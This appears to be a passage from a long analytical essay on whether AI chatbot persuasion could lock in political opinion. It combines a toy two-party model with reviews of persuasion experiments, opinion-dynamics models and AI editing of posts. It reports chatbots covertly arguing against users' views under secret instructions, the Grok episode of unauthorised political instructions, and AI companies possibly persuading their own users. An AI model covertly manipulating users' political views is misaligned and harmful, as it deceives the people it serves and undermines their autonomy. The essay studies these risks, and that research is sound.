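AI companies stay in business whichever party governs, and they already have the audience that campaigns struggle to reach. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that wanted to persuade its own users would pay only to run the model. At 5 cents a conversation, and with the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assume, it could win someone over for about $1, around 2 percent of their lowest estimate for a campaign. The real figure would be higher, since someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may not want to discuss tuition fees, and users who noticed the attempt might leave. Still, the company's cost advantage would be much larger than any that one party is likely to have over the other.

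A model's ordinary political leanings may not be enough to persuade people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models seemed moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on particular topics cancelled out in the average. People who discussed a policy with a model not instructed to take a side did not detectably change their views. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, attitudes shifted by over 10 points compared with those conversations. People moved less when the model argued against their own party, which would be a problem for Party A, since it needs to win over most of Party B's supporters. The experiment did not test whether a mild slant adds up over years of daily use.

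A company can very easily give its model such instructions, as an episode with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, showed. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so out of place. A slant would have been much harder to spot if it had appeared only when someone asked about South Africa, or if developers had built it into the model through training.

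Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have access to the best models, developers could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppose both Lorvian parties rent the same model and have a persuasion cost of 2, so that no lock is possible. If the developer then stops its model from arguing against the toll, and Party B's cost returns to 10, Party A can lock in the toll from 30 percent support. Party A keeps this advantage when it leaves office, unless Party B can find another model or pressure the developer.

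Governments put pressure on AI companies over politics. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Where parties alternate in office, the rival party eventually gains this kind of power too, since the next president can issue a different order.

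The text that models learn from is harder to replace. In a country where the state controls the press, much of the available writing about politics may follow the government's line. A new government can change what state media publish from then on, but the old articles stay in the training data unless developers remove them. Some of the outgoing government's influence could therefore persist into its rival's term, though it would probably be weak, given what Aldahoul and colleagues found about models without instructions.

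Suppliers may not want to help either party win for good. In their 2025 paper *AI and Social Media*, Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius model a platform that can make money from subscriptions or targeted advertising. When two parties compete, the platform may earn more from advertising, which drives voters and then the parties further apart. When one party is dominant, the platform earns more from subscriptions. So in this model the harm comes from a close contest. A platform that profits from a close contest has a reason to sell to both parties, and equal access would make it harder for either party to lock in public opinion.

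Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders take a similar view in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, published on Schneier on Security. They expect any advantage one side gains from AI to be temporary, while AI companies make money whichever side is ahead.

But suppliers also have their own policies to defend. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), groups with ties to the AI industry put large sums into the 2026 midterms, and the fight over AI drew tens of millions of dollars in total. An AI company may not care about motorway tolls, but it may care a great deal about AI regulation. On that issue, it would benefit if public opinion stayed locked in under both parties, and it would not have to give up its influence after an election.

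### Could cheap tools favour challengers?

Cheap persuasion may most help people who had few ways to persuade others before. A big party already has consultants, canvassers and friendly journalists, while a small group may have none. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that widely available AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. In the model, this would reduce k_B by more than k_A, which moves the lock further away from Party A and eventually makes the lock impossible.

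Schneier and Sanders describe an early contest of this kind, which began when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on internet regulation in 2017. Broadband companies arranged for millions of fraudulent comments opposing regulation, and a 19-year-old student responded with millions in favour. Both used software that was primitive by today's standards. The student could match an industry in volume, though neither set of comments showed much about what the public wanted.

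Challengers to sitting politicians have also used AI. Deseret News (2026) describes a 40-second AI video of the Texas senator John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic candidate for his seat. Ken Paxton, who was running against Cornyn in the Republican primary, paid for it. But Paxton was the state's attorney general, so he already had plenty of other ways to get attention.

Kunievsky's model understates the threat to a lock from a challenger that can campaign before taking office. Suppose Party B can run one campaign near the end of Party A's term and another once it governs. Together, these cost half as much as a single large campaign, as with a reversal spread over two terms. If Party A does not respond to the first campaign, and Party B knows in advance that it will want to abolish the toll, the support needed to lock in the toll rises from 82 percent to about 95 percent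 (ignoring discounting). To build that support from an even split, Party A's persuasion costs would have to be less than about 22 percent of Party B's, instead of 45 percent.

However, a challenger still needs an audience. AI can write its messages and make its videos for almost nothing, but the challenger has to pay for airtime or attract followers. Videos that supporters share for free will mostly reach people who already agree. A party with more money or a larger following could therefore keep much of its advantage even if both sides had the same AI.

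## Can AI persuasion move enough people for long enough?

The calculations so far assume that a government can move opinion as far as it is willing to pay for, and that opinion then stays there. We can check both assumptions against experiments with chatbots. People give their view of a policy, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then give their view again. Their views change enough to make a semi-lock look possible, but most of the effect fades within months, and few people have such conversations unless a researcher pays them.

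### How far one conversation moves people

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report on 76,977 British adults who talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

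A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6 for a 200-word message by the same model. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The later stages of training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points and the August 2024 version 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved people 2.3 points more than just telling it to be persuasive. Combining all the researchers' methods moved people 16 points on average, and 26 points among those who had initially disagreed, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025). The same methods made the models less accurate.

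Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The effects it measured were smaller overall, at 2.5 to 4 points according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). So a party with exclusive data about voters may not persuade them much better than its rival, though the data could still help it choose which voters to target.

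Election candidates are a harder test because voters have usually heard a lot about them already. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the main results on a 100-point scale. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

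Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot increased the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot increased the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Mark Carney increased his share by 5.0 points, and the one supporting Pierre Poilievre increased his by 7.2 points. When the researchers stopped the pro-Poilievre chatbot from using facts and evidence, its effect fell to 2.5 points.

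Chatbots are also more persuasive than people, at least in writing. In the 2026 experiments that included professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Coaching did little to help, as the debaters still lost by 4.1 points after they had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

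AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. This reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The advantage therefore seems to come from how much information a model can deliver in writing, and might be much smaller in a 30-second advertisement.

These scale points measure how much people agree with a policy, not what share of them support it. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 on the agreement scale has changed sides, but a larger move from 20 to 40 leaves them opposed. Hackenburg and colleagues report a figure closer to the input required for the model. Of the people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

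Suppose Party A inherits 65 percent support for the toll and every opponent has a conversation like this. If 48 percent of them change sides and no supporter does, support rises to 82 percent, the semi-lock level when *k* is 10. This estimate is optimistic, since some of those participants might have changed their answers anyway and people who volunteer for online studies may be easier to persuade. Still, the immediate effect of a good conversation is about as large as Party A needs, so its difficulty is getting everyone to have one.

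### When people use a chatbot for something else

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people who had not come to a chatbot to discuss politics. They built a chatbot with web search and other usual features, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used the chatbot for about four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups.

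For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the participants used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. It was supposed to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their position.

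Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also counted how many people would have voted differently on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error of zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

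The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen the subject because it connects easily with jobs, money and AI. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 percent still never encountered the subject, even though the researchers were also paying people to have at least ten conversations a week.

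Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions increased the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for people who heard an argument because of the instructions, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

Most of the rest is probably because the chatbot said so little about basic income in the covert conversations, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the covert effect may also have worn off, because people might have heard the arguments weeks before the researchers measured it, whereas they measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The average effect was about 0.10 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, but this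 is only weak evidence because these people were not a random group.

A company could tell its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but this would make the persuasion easier to notice. Even the restrained version led people to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. A reputation for bias also makes a chatbot less persuasive, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

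Some people do bring up politics themselves. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates that up to 13 percent of eligible British voters used conversational AI to look for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election, but they may have done so only once or twice. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 percent were about elections and voting, though 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

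A chatbot that leaned the same way on all those subjects would have many more chances to persuade than one that argued only about basic income. The experiment did not test this, and it cannot rule out larger effects from a model trained to persuade, from biased search results, or from years of use. But most participants probably had no firm view of basic income, so covert persuasion might do even less on an issue that divides the parties. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again after four weeks but cancelled because the covert effect was so small. As a result, we don't know how long either effect lasted.

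A 1-point shift could still decide a close election, so covert persuasion might help Party A stay in office without bringing the public close to a semi-lock.

### Weaker opinions and milder ones

To lock in public opinion, Party A needs to get many people on its side and keep them there. So it matters whether AI is better at creating supporters or at creating doubt.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. The model tried to strengthen some people's existing views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, and to weaken other people's. A third group talked about something other than politics. Conversations meant to weaken views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but those meant to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

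People can become less confident in an opinion without changing it. If Party A made the toll's opponents less confident, some might later switch to supporting it, but the support share would not change until they did. Party B could do the same to the toll's supporters. And if AI cannot make people more confident, Party A has no obvious way to use it to protect a majority once it has one. Party B would probably find it easier to win back people who are unsure why they support the toll.

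There is some evidence that AI can motivate a party's supporters to vote. Lin and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot that favoured their candidate made American voters rate their likelihood of voting 2 to 3 points higher on a 100-point scale. They found no clear overall effect in Canada. Higher turnout could help a party win office, but it would not change how many people agree with it.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could make opinions more moderate. In the first of two trials, 811 Americans rated their support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, from stopping all aid to doing whatever it took to help Ukraine win. The trial excluded anyone who started at the midpoint, which was to keep aid at its current level. Some participants then talked for up to six minutes to a chatbot that tried to move them to the midpoint,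 while the others talked to one that encouraged them to keep their opinion.

On average, the first chatbot brought people about 0.4 scale points closer to the middle than the second did, and the effect was still detectable a month later. Most people, however, did not change their answer. In the second trial, on immigration, a chatbot, a paid human persuader and a page of text all had similar effects.

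These results don't show that AI pushes the public towards Kunievsky's even split, because polarization as Walter measures it can fall without anyone switching sides. If a chatbot persuaded both the 65 percent who support the toll and the 35 percent who oppose it to hold their views more mildly, Walter would count a large fall in polarization, but support would stay at 65 percent. In the Ukraine trial, only 0.5 percent of participants switched sides. Walter also instructed the chatbots to move people to the middle, so the trials don't show which way AI would push opinion if a party used it to win.

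The basic income experiment compares building support for a policy with eroding it more directly. In the open conversations, the chatbot moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations against the policy but opponents only 0.22 towards it. If it is generally easier to talk people out of a policy than into one, Party B would need less persuasion to break a lock than Party A needed to build it. But the experiment covered only one policy, and many people who like the idea of a basic income may never have heard the case against it.

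### How quickly the effects fade

Hackenburg and colleagues have the longest follow-up. In September 2026 they contacted their participants again, and 2,782 re-rated the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier (median ten). Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect on charitable giving, which they tested separately with real money, was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

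The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included a follow-up after one month, when 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Lin and colleagues estimate that just over a third of the effect on Americans' candidate preferences lasted for more than a month. They based this on whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their original answer. But survey answers vary a little from day to day, so this method could find some persistence even if the chatbot had done nothing. When they directly compared the people who had talked to the two chatbots, 26 percent of the effect remained, which they could not distinguish from zero.

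Velez and colleagues ran a pilot test on a different subject, in which a chatbot told some people that social media was good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The two groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks.

Some effects last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people who had either an ordinary conversation or one meant to make them more willing to admit they might be wrong. The effect was just as large two weeks later. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), conversations with GPT-3.5 about free trade and legal markets in kidneys still had some effect after 18 weeks. When the researcher tested each type of argument separately, though, only the conversations that relied on stories still had an effect after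 seven weeks.

| Subject of the conversation | Time since the conversation | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| British policies (2025 experiments) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Harris and Trump | Over a month | A quarter to a third |
| Social media | 9 weeks | 16% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| British policies (2026 experiments) | About 10 months | 14% |

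The fading seems to slow down. If 60 percent of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about one ten-thousandth would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh remained. The participants and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the effect seems to fade within weeks while a small part lasts much longer. The size of that part is uncertain, because the margin of error around 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, which would put retention anywhere from about 3 to 26 percent. Ten months is also much shorter than a four-year term.

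### What fading does to a semi-lock

Kunievsky's model has no fading, but we can add it to the two-term version. Let *r* be retention, the fraction of Party A's shift in opinion that survives until Party B's turn. To have a shift of *x* left by then, Party A must first move opinion by *x*/*r*, which costs

*k*(*x*/*r*)² = *kx*²/*r*².

If only a fraction *r* of the effect lasts, the push has to be 1/*r* times as large as it would be if the whole effect lasted, and it costs 1/*r*² times as much. At 14 percent retention, that is about 7 times as large and 51 times as expensive.

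Suppose that only the support Party A adds will fade, while the support it inherited stays put. The support Party A must inherit to build a lock then rises from ½ + Δ(1 − √(βπ)) to

½ + Δ(1 − *r*√(βπ)).

The table uses the same numbers as before (*H* = 1, *k* = 10, β = 0.9 and π = 0.5), which put the lock at 82 percent.

| Retention (*r*) | Size of push needed | Cost of push | Support Party A must inherit |
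|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time | 1 time | 60% |
| 58% | 1.7 times | 3 times | 69% |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 6 times | 73% |
| 14% | 7 times | 51 times | 79% |

In the last row, Party A needs only 3 more points of lasting support, but to get them it has to add 21 points at first, which means winning over practically every remaining opponent. If it inherits 65 percent support, it would have to add 119 points, but only 35 are available.

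This limit holds however little Party A spends to persuade each person. If persuasion didn't fade, a party whose costs were a tenth of its rival's could build a lock from any starting point. Because it does fade, Party A can run out of people to persuade before it builds one. From an even split, it can gain at most 50 points and must keep 32 of them, so even free persuasion fails if retention is below about 63 percent. At 14 percent retention, a party that persuades for free must start with at least 79 percent support.

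Party B's own persuasion has to last only long enough to abolish the toll, because opinion decides the policy in the term when Party B governs. Fading therefore makes it much harder to create a lock, without making the lock harder to break.

Party A could try to avoid this by campaigning just before it leaves office, so that less of the effect would fade before Party B takes over. Support might then be at 82 percent on Party B's first day. But in a real four-year term, Party B could leave the toll alone for a year and let the majority shrink by itself.

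AI persuasion would have a larger lasting effect than these figures imply if a new majority attracted further support, for example because people like to agree with their neighbours. The effect would be smaller if retention after four years is well below 14 percent, as it may be.

### Would repeating the message help?

Nearly all of these follow-ups measure how much of a single conversation's effect remains, but a government or an AI company could keep persuading the same people for years.

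Suppose a conversation adds 10 points of support, of which 40 percent remains a month later. If everyone has a new conversation each month and the tenth works as well as the first, the total approaches

10/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

Starting from 65 percent, support would eventually rise to 82 percent after each conversation and fall to 72 percent before the next. Even a monthly political conversation with every Lorvian would therefore keep support at the lock-in level only briefly, and Party B could act a few weeks after a conversation.

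More frequent conversations could keep support higher, but somebody would have to continue them throughout Party B's term. In Kunievsky's model, Party A could not do this because only the government can persuade. If a party could campaign from opposition, it would have to keep paying to maintain its majority. Party B would then have to stop or outspend that campaign, rather than reverse a lasting change Party A had made while in office. An AI company would be better placed to continue the conversations.

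The assumption that later conversations work as well as earlier ones could be wrong in either direction. People may tire of arguments they have already heard, or they may come to trust a chatbot they use every day. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effects of covert persuasion built up. Their weekly surveys showed no clear upward trend. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion heard over twice as many persuasive arguments as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. The doses were small, though, so this is weak evidence about repeated conversations in which the chatbot persuades openly.

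A four-year term has 26 eight-week periods. If covert persuasion added 1 point in each and nothing faded, the total would be 26 points, enough to take support from 56 percent to the lock. If only 16 percent of the effect survived from one period to the next, as in the social media pilot, the total would never exceed about 1.2 points. Retention therefore matters far more here than the size of the initial effect.

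*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people through repeated conversations over four weeks. The chatbot helped them tell true claims from false ones, slightly more in the last week than in the first. But when they judged new items without it, they did no better than before, and their accuracy declined over the month. Judging news differs from forming an opinion about a toll, but in this study repeated conversations kept the chatbot useful without making its effect last once people were on their own.

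Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it, and Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a subject for future research. Sustaining the effect would not be enough for Party A, because the majority also has to last after the conversations stop.

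## Could persuasion create groups of opinion that sustain themselves?

Most of a chatbot conversation's effect fades within months, so Party A has to keep campaigning to hold a majority it builds this way. But Lorvians also talk to each other. If a campaign persuaded enough of them that they began to sustain one another's views, Party A could stop paying for the campaign and keep its majority. We can't tell from the support share whether this has happened, because it measures only how many people favour the toll, not whom they listen to.

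### People who listen only to similar views

Since the 1950s, researchers have modelled how people influence each other by assuming that each person repeatedly averages their opinion with other people's. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson showed that this averaging brings everyone to the same opinion unless the population is split into groups that don't influence each other. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to explain communities that stay divided.

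One answer is that people ignore views too far from their own, an assumption that modellers call bounded confidence. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, give each person an opinion between 0 and 1 and set a confidence distance, ε. In every round, all of them simultaneously adopt the average of the opinions within ε of their own, with their own included:

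*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = the average of *x*ⱼ(*t*) over every person *j* with |*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)| ≤ ε.

Opinions never change order under this rule. If a gap wider than ε opens between two neighbouring opinions, it never closes, because nobody on one side listens to anybody on the other. Hegselmann and Krause gave 625 simulated people random starting opinions. The group ended with 38 different opinions when ε was 0.01, two when it was 0.15, and one when it was 0.25.

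Suppose seven Lorvians discuss whether to abolish the toll. An opinion of 0 means completely against abolition and 1 means completely in favour, so anyone below 0.5 supports the toll. The confidence distance is 0.25. (This example is not in Hegselmann and Krause's paper, but it follows their rule.)

| | Without a push | With the middle person moved to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
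| Round 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.275, 0.5, 0.725, 0.8, 0.8 | Four at 0.2, three at 0.8 |
| Round 4 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.73, 0.73 | No change |
| Round 6 | Three at 0.38, one at 0.5, three at 0.62 | No change |
| Round 7 | Seven at 0.5 | No change |

The person at 0.5 listens to the people at 0.3 and 0.7, who don't listen to each other. Without persuasion, this person draws the two sides together, and everyone is at 0.5 after seven rounds. If Party A first persuades that person to move to 0.2, nobody remains between 0.3 and 0.7, so the two sides no longer influence each other. After one round, four people are at 0.2 and three are at 0.8, and they stay there. Each group is an opinion cluster, whose members' views stay close together and no longer respond to views outside it. Party A has a majority of about 57 percent and needs no further persuasion to keep it.

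A much smaller push would also work. The middle person is out of reach of the person at 0.7 anywhere below 0.45, so moving them only to 0.44 leaves four people at about 0.26 and three at 0.8. To reverse that majority by winning over one person, Party B would have to move one of the four to about 0.51, because the other three would draw that person back from anywhere closer. That push of 0.25 would cost about 17 times as much as Party A's push of 0.06 if costs rise with the square of the distance.

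But Party A has to act early. After six rounds the two outer groups are 0.24 apart and listen to each other directly, so moving the person in the middle can no longer separate them.

The example also shows that a more united public isn't necessarily more firmly locked in. Suppose that Party A instead persuades its firmest opponent to move from 0.9 to 0.8. The two sides then merge, and all seven people end up at about 0.49. Party B can reverse this majority by shifting everyone by a little over 0.01, even though support for the toll is 100 percent, which by Kunievsky's measure should be the hardest level to reverse. The 57 percent majority is much harder to reverse because its members have stopped listening to the other side.

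### How to break up a cluster

One push was enough because there were only seven people and a single link between the sides. If 625 people are spread evenly over the scale, everyone has more than 150 neighbours within 0.25. To cut this group in two at the start, Party A would have to move everyone out of a band more than 0.25 wide, which is about 156 people, or a quarter of the population.

A government might do better to change whom people listen to. Hegselmann and Krause also modelled people who took account of more distant opinions on one side of their own than on the other, and the eventual consensus moved toward that side. Teaching people to distrust the opposition's newspapers might have a similar effect, even if the government never argued for its own policy.

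Either way, Party A would need to know a great deal about who thinks what. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) studies the "campaign problem", in which one strategic participant can state any opinion in each round and wants as many people as possible to hold views within a target range by a set date. Finding the best sequence of statements was extremely difficult even with very few people and ten rounds. With two strategic participants, the problem becomes a game between them, which is harder still.

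Breaking up a cluster can be easier. Suppose Party B can add one voice to the discussion between the four Lorvians at 0.2 and the three at 0.8. The four would ignore a voice arguing for 0.8, but they listen if it argues for 0.45, which is just within their confidence distance, and they move to 0.25. The voice then argues for 0.50, 0.55 and so on, moving the four by 0.05 each round. After five rounds the two groups are close enough to hear each other, and after the sixth all seven are at 0.57, in favour of abolition. Party A could add its own voice to hold the four in place, but then the cluster would need upkeep again.

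Clusters can also disappear without any campaign. In *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, Su, Chen and Hong (2015) add a small random change to each person's opinion in every round to represent influences like news and second thoughts. If these changes never exceed half the confidence distance (0.125 for the seven Lorvians), all clusters eventually merge. The merged group wanders across the scale and reaches both ends again and again, so no view is locked in.

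The proof doesn't show how soon clusters merge. It relies on random changes pushing both sides towards the middle for several rounds in a row, which is extremely unlikely in a large population. Su and colleagues show three clusters merging in a simulation with very small random changes, but the simulation had only 20 people. In a country of millions, a majority might still last through several elections.

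The more serious problem is that people sometimes listen to views far from their own. When Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz gave simulated people a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking account of someone beyond the confidence distance, all the clusters merged (*Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, 2016). Real people seem much more open than this. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, almost half of those who opposed a position supported it after one conversation with an AI, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that people ignore distant views.

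Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues found that clusters return if people also have a 10 percent chance in each round of switching to a random opinion, but disappear again if the chance is 50 percent. These switches could represent outside influences, or newcomers who replace people who leave. At 10 percent, the clusters keep losing and gaining members, and a cluster that vanishes tends to re-form. This may explain why societies stay divided, but it does little to help Party A, which needs one particular cluster to stay larger than the rest. The clusters' sizes can change even when the overall pattern lasts for a long time.

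### When AI edits what people say to each other

In most persuasion experiments, a chatbot argues with one person. AI also changes what people say to each other, for example when it rewrites a social media post before others read it. Velez and colleagues found that a covertly persuasive chatbot rarely got a chance to discuss its assigned subject. An editing tool doesn't have this problem, because the user has already chosen to write about politics.

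Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to draft or improve posts while preserving the original meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinion expressed, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so switching supplier might not remove the slant. The main analysis counts only edits that left a post on its original side, since few users would publish the opposite of what they meant.

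Tsirtsis and colleagues model how such edits might affect a whole network. In their model, people never entirely abandon the opinion they started with. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of that original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions their contacts seem to hold, with weight 1 − λ. The AI shifts every post a fraction *s* of the way towards a fixed opinion, so it acts like an extra neighbour whom everyone shares and whose opinion never changes.

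If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the eventual shift in average opinion is the AI's effect on a single round of posts multiplied by

(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)*s*).

Suppose average opinion on abolishing the toll starts at 0.5 and the AI pulls each post a tenth of the way towards 0.2. One round of edits lowers the average post by 0.03. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3, average opinion eventually falls by almost twice that amount, to 0.44. If the weight is 0.1, average opinion eventually falls by nearly five times the effect of one round, to 0.36.

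Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, 60 percent of whom always let the AI edit their posts. Opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of the edits alone. The shift was largest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. In Kunievsky's model, by contrast, a party facing an evenly divided public can't profitably lock in opinion unless it can persuade at lower cost than its rival.

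But the shift depends on the AI continuing to edit, so it is not lock-in. If Party B took office and switched the tool off, average opinion in the toll example would return to 0.5. With a weight of 0.3 on original opinions, 30 percent of the remaining shift would disappear each round. The effect would last longer if people came to regard their new opinions as their own, but in the main model original opinions never change.

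The simulation also assumes that other people's edited posts change readers' minds. The researchers measured how models alter text, not how people respond to it. Users may reject an edit that doesn't sound like them, and a tool may not stay available for long. LinkedIn has since withdrawn the post-improvement feature that partly inspired the research.

But a platform can easily change the slant. X has a feature that uses Grok to explain posts, and Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced it with 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. When a post was pro-choice, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported it and 10 percent opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and 4 percent opposed it. They traced the difference to one of four guidelines in X's published instructions, which was to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, they could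 no longer detect a bias. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, so Grok may lean differently on newer posts or other subjects.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real people that gives a first idea of what happens when AI joins the discussion itself. The researchers filled a 25-position grid with statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. A participant at each position saw the neighbouring statements, picked the one the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it. A new participant then took over, for eight rounds in all. One grid used only people, one mixed people with Grok, and others used only Grok.

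Opinions ended up closest together in the mixed grid, where the variance was 0.20, compared with 0.45 among people alone. The side that started slightly behind disappeared from the mixed grid. But Gaubert and colleagues ran the mixed and human grids only once each, and their 21 runs of the Grok-only grid varied so much that a difference of this size could easily be chance. They also asked participants to look for agreement. When they told Grok to give its own opinion instead, its grids stayed considerably more divided.

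### Models that learn from the people they advise

AI might also hold opinions in place without anyone intending it. Developers train models on what people write, the models change their users' views, and developers then train new models on what those users write.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a population stuck with false beliefs. In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person makes a slightly inaccurate measurement and consults the same AI, which combines everybody's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the AI's answer as fresh evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become more confident, and the AI learns from these more confident beliefs in the next round.

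What happens next depends on trust. Let *n* be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. If

*n*λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. If it is below 1, people's own measurements win and everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, the loop runs out of control as soon as both weights exceed 0.1.

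A country of millions would seem to meet this condition easily if the AI gave each person the same weight regardless of population size. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI did the same and gave each person a weight of 1/*n*, the condition would become λ₂ > 1, so the loop would run out of control only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

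In the same equations, the error would fade if people later became sceptical enough to bring the product below 1. The double-counted evidence would gradually lose its influence, and people's beliefs would again depend mainly on their own measurements. A new government could try to encourage this scepticism by publicising the AI's mistakes.

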